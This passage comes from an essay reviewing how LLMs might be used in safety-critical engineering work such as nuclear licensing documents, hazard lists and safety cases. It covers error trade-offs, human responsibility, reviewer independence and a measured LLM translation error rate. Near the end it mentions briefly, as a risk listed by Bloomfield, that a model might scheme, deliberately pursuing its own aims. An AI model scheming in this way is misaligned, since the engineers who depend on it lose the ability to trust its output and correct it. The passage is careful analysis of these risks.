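This is about one burst in 22,000 years, which would raise the new system's rate from 1 burst in 10,000 years to 1.45. Nobody could detect that difference by watching the plant. If the LLM brought the replacement forward by five years, it could add five times as much risk before the benefit disappeared. The argument is therefore strongest when the existing hazard is severe and the tool saves years, and weakest when it saves a few weeks on a system that is already safe.

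The time saving is uncertain too. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that properly checking licensing documents written by an LLM would take longer than writing them without one. They cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, but the study tested tools from early 2025 on programming tasks. The Idaho analysts expected a saving, but this was only an estimate. Even if AI does save time, the public benefits only if paperwork was delaying the safer plant.

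The argument also counts only the total number of lives, although someone killed by an automated car gains nothing from the lives it saves elsewhere. Cummings contrasts generative AI, which reached the market after about six years with no military development, with military drones, which had 30 years of development before their first deployment, during which the armed forces bore the early failures. She accepts that developers cannot perfect such systems in simulation alone. She proposes physical test ranges, where machines can meet difficult conditions without endangering the public, and a national research programme on hallucinations.

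AI tools make this problem easier to avoid. A self-driving car has to drive to gain experience, but an LLM can analyse old projects with known accidents, or work alongside a team that never sees its output, without putting anyone near a reactor at risk. The need to learn from experience is therefore a good reason to let engineers experiment with an unproven drafting tool, but a poor reason to rely on it.

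### Keeping people responsible

Bucaioni and colleagues try to gain the benefits of generative AI while following the principles behind certification. They want human responsibility, independent checking, and ethical, legal and social concerns considered from the start. They reject fully autonomous AI agents for developing safety-critical systems and want LLMs used as collaborators in a process that people control.

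Their most useful rule is that engineers should treat each automated step as a potential loss of control unless someone can formally justify that its result is correct. Such a justification is possible for the voting code but not for a hazard list, so the engineers would have to keep control of the list in some other way, presumably by doing much of the analysis themselves.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Some of its terms also need clearer definitions. An agent that revises code overnight is not fully autonomous if an engineer approves the result in the morning, but the engineer may have very little control. A better test would be whether the engineer made the important decisions and had time to understand the changes.

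The plan for independent checking is also hard to reconcile with the original principle. It would make assurance an interactive activity during development, with LLM agents built into the workflow, instead of an inspection at the end. This could reveal problems sooner, but an assessor who helps steer the design every day is no longer independent. A project could have both early feedback and independence by keeping a separate assessor for the finished work.

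### Who has to justify what?

Bloomfield writes that for now engineers should justify using AI, and that in future they should justify not using it. This is a sensible way to handle AI's lack of a track record, since those who want to use it bear the burden of proof until it has one.

His early experiments show why safety cases still carry the burden of verification. He had Gemini Pro translate 285 real safety claims into a simple logical form, and it altered or lost the meaning of 36 (about 13 percent). In one case it dropped the words "necessary to support safe operations". Translating the logic back into English exposed many of the errors, but this check could miss a mistake made consistently in both directions.

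He also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for objections to an existing project's claims. They listed about 40, and he used the overlap between the two models to estimate a total of about 70 objections, though he called the estimate speculative. The models found the general class of the objection he considered most important, but not the objection itself. He found the exercise helpful and "somewhat addictive", and warned that it can displace actual thinking.

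Bloomfield does not say exactly what would shift the burden, but he wants researchers to measure effects on understanding separately from effects on efficiency. Researchers could therefore compare how many hazards engineers miss with and without an LLM, then ask both groups a month later how the plant behaves when something fails. A firm would also need to know that its own reviewers catch the tool's errors at a rate above break-even. A good result for code would not carry over to hazard lists, so the burden would shift separately for each task.

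In Britain, the test of gross disproportion could lead to engineers being required to use LLMs for some tasks. Under this test, engineers must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and an extra check by an LLM that reliably finds hazards engineers miss would count as a precaution. This could happen fairly soon for checking finished hazard lists, because the check is cheap and leaves the engineers' own work in place. Replacing that work with an LLM would need far more evidence.

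Stronger models could make the work safer even if review gets worse. Suppose a draft that used to contain 15 errors now contains 1.5 on average. Even if reviewers become careless and catch only half of them, 0.75 errors remain, which is fewer than the one error left in the human work in the earlier break-even example. This depends on models becoming more reliable in practice, and the New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, argues that benchmark scores have risen without a matching improvement in real-world reliability.

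But somebody still has to show that the model makes only 1.5 errors on this kind of work and that the remaining errors are no more dangerous than before. Releasing a stronger model does not provide that evidence, and it makes some of the older evidence out of date. A more fluent model may also be more persuasive when it is wrong, and Bloomfield lists scheming, in which a model deliberately pursues its own aims, among the risks that ordinary automation did not have. Greater capability would not by itself give engineers the understanding they need to take responsibility for a plant. A stronger model could help them gain it if they use the model to question their own analysis, but it could just as easily tempt them to stop doing that analysis.
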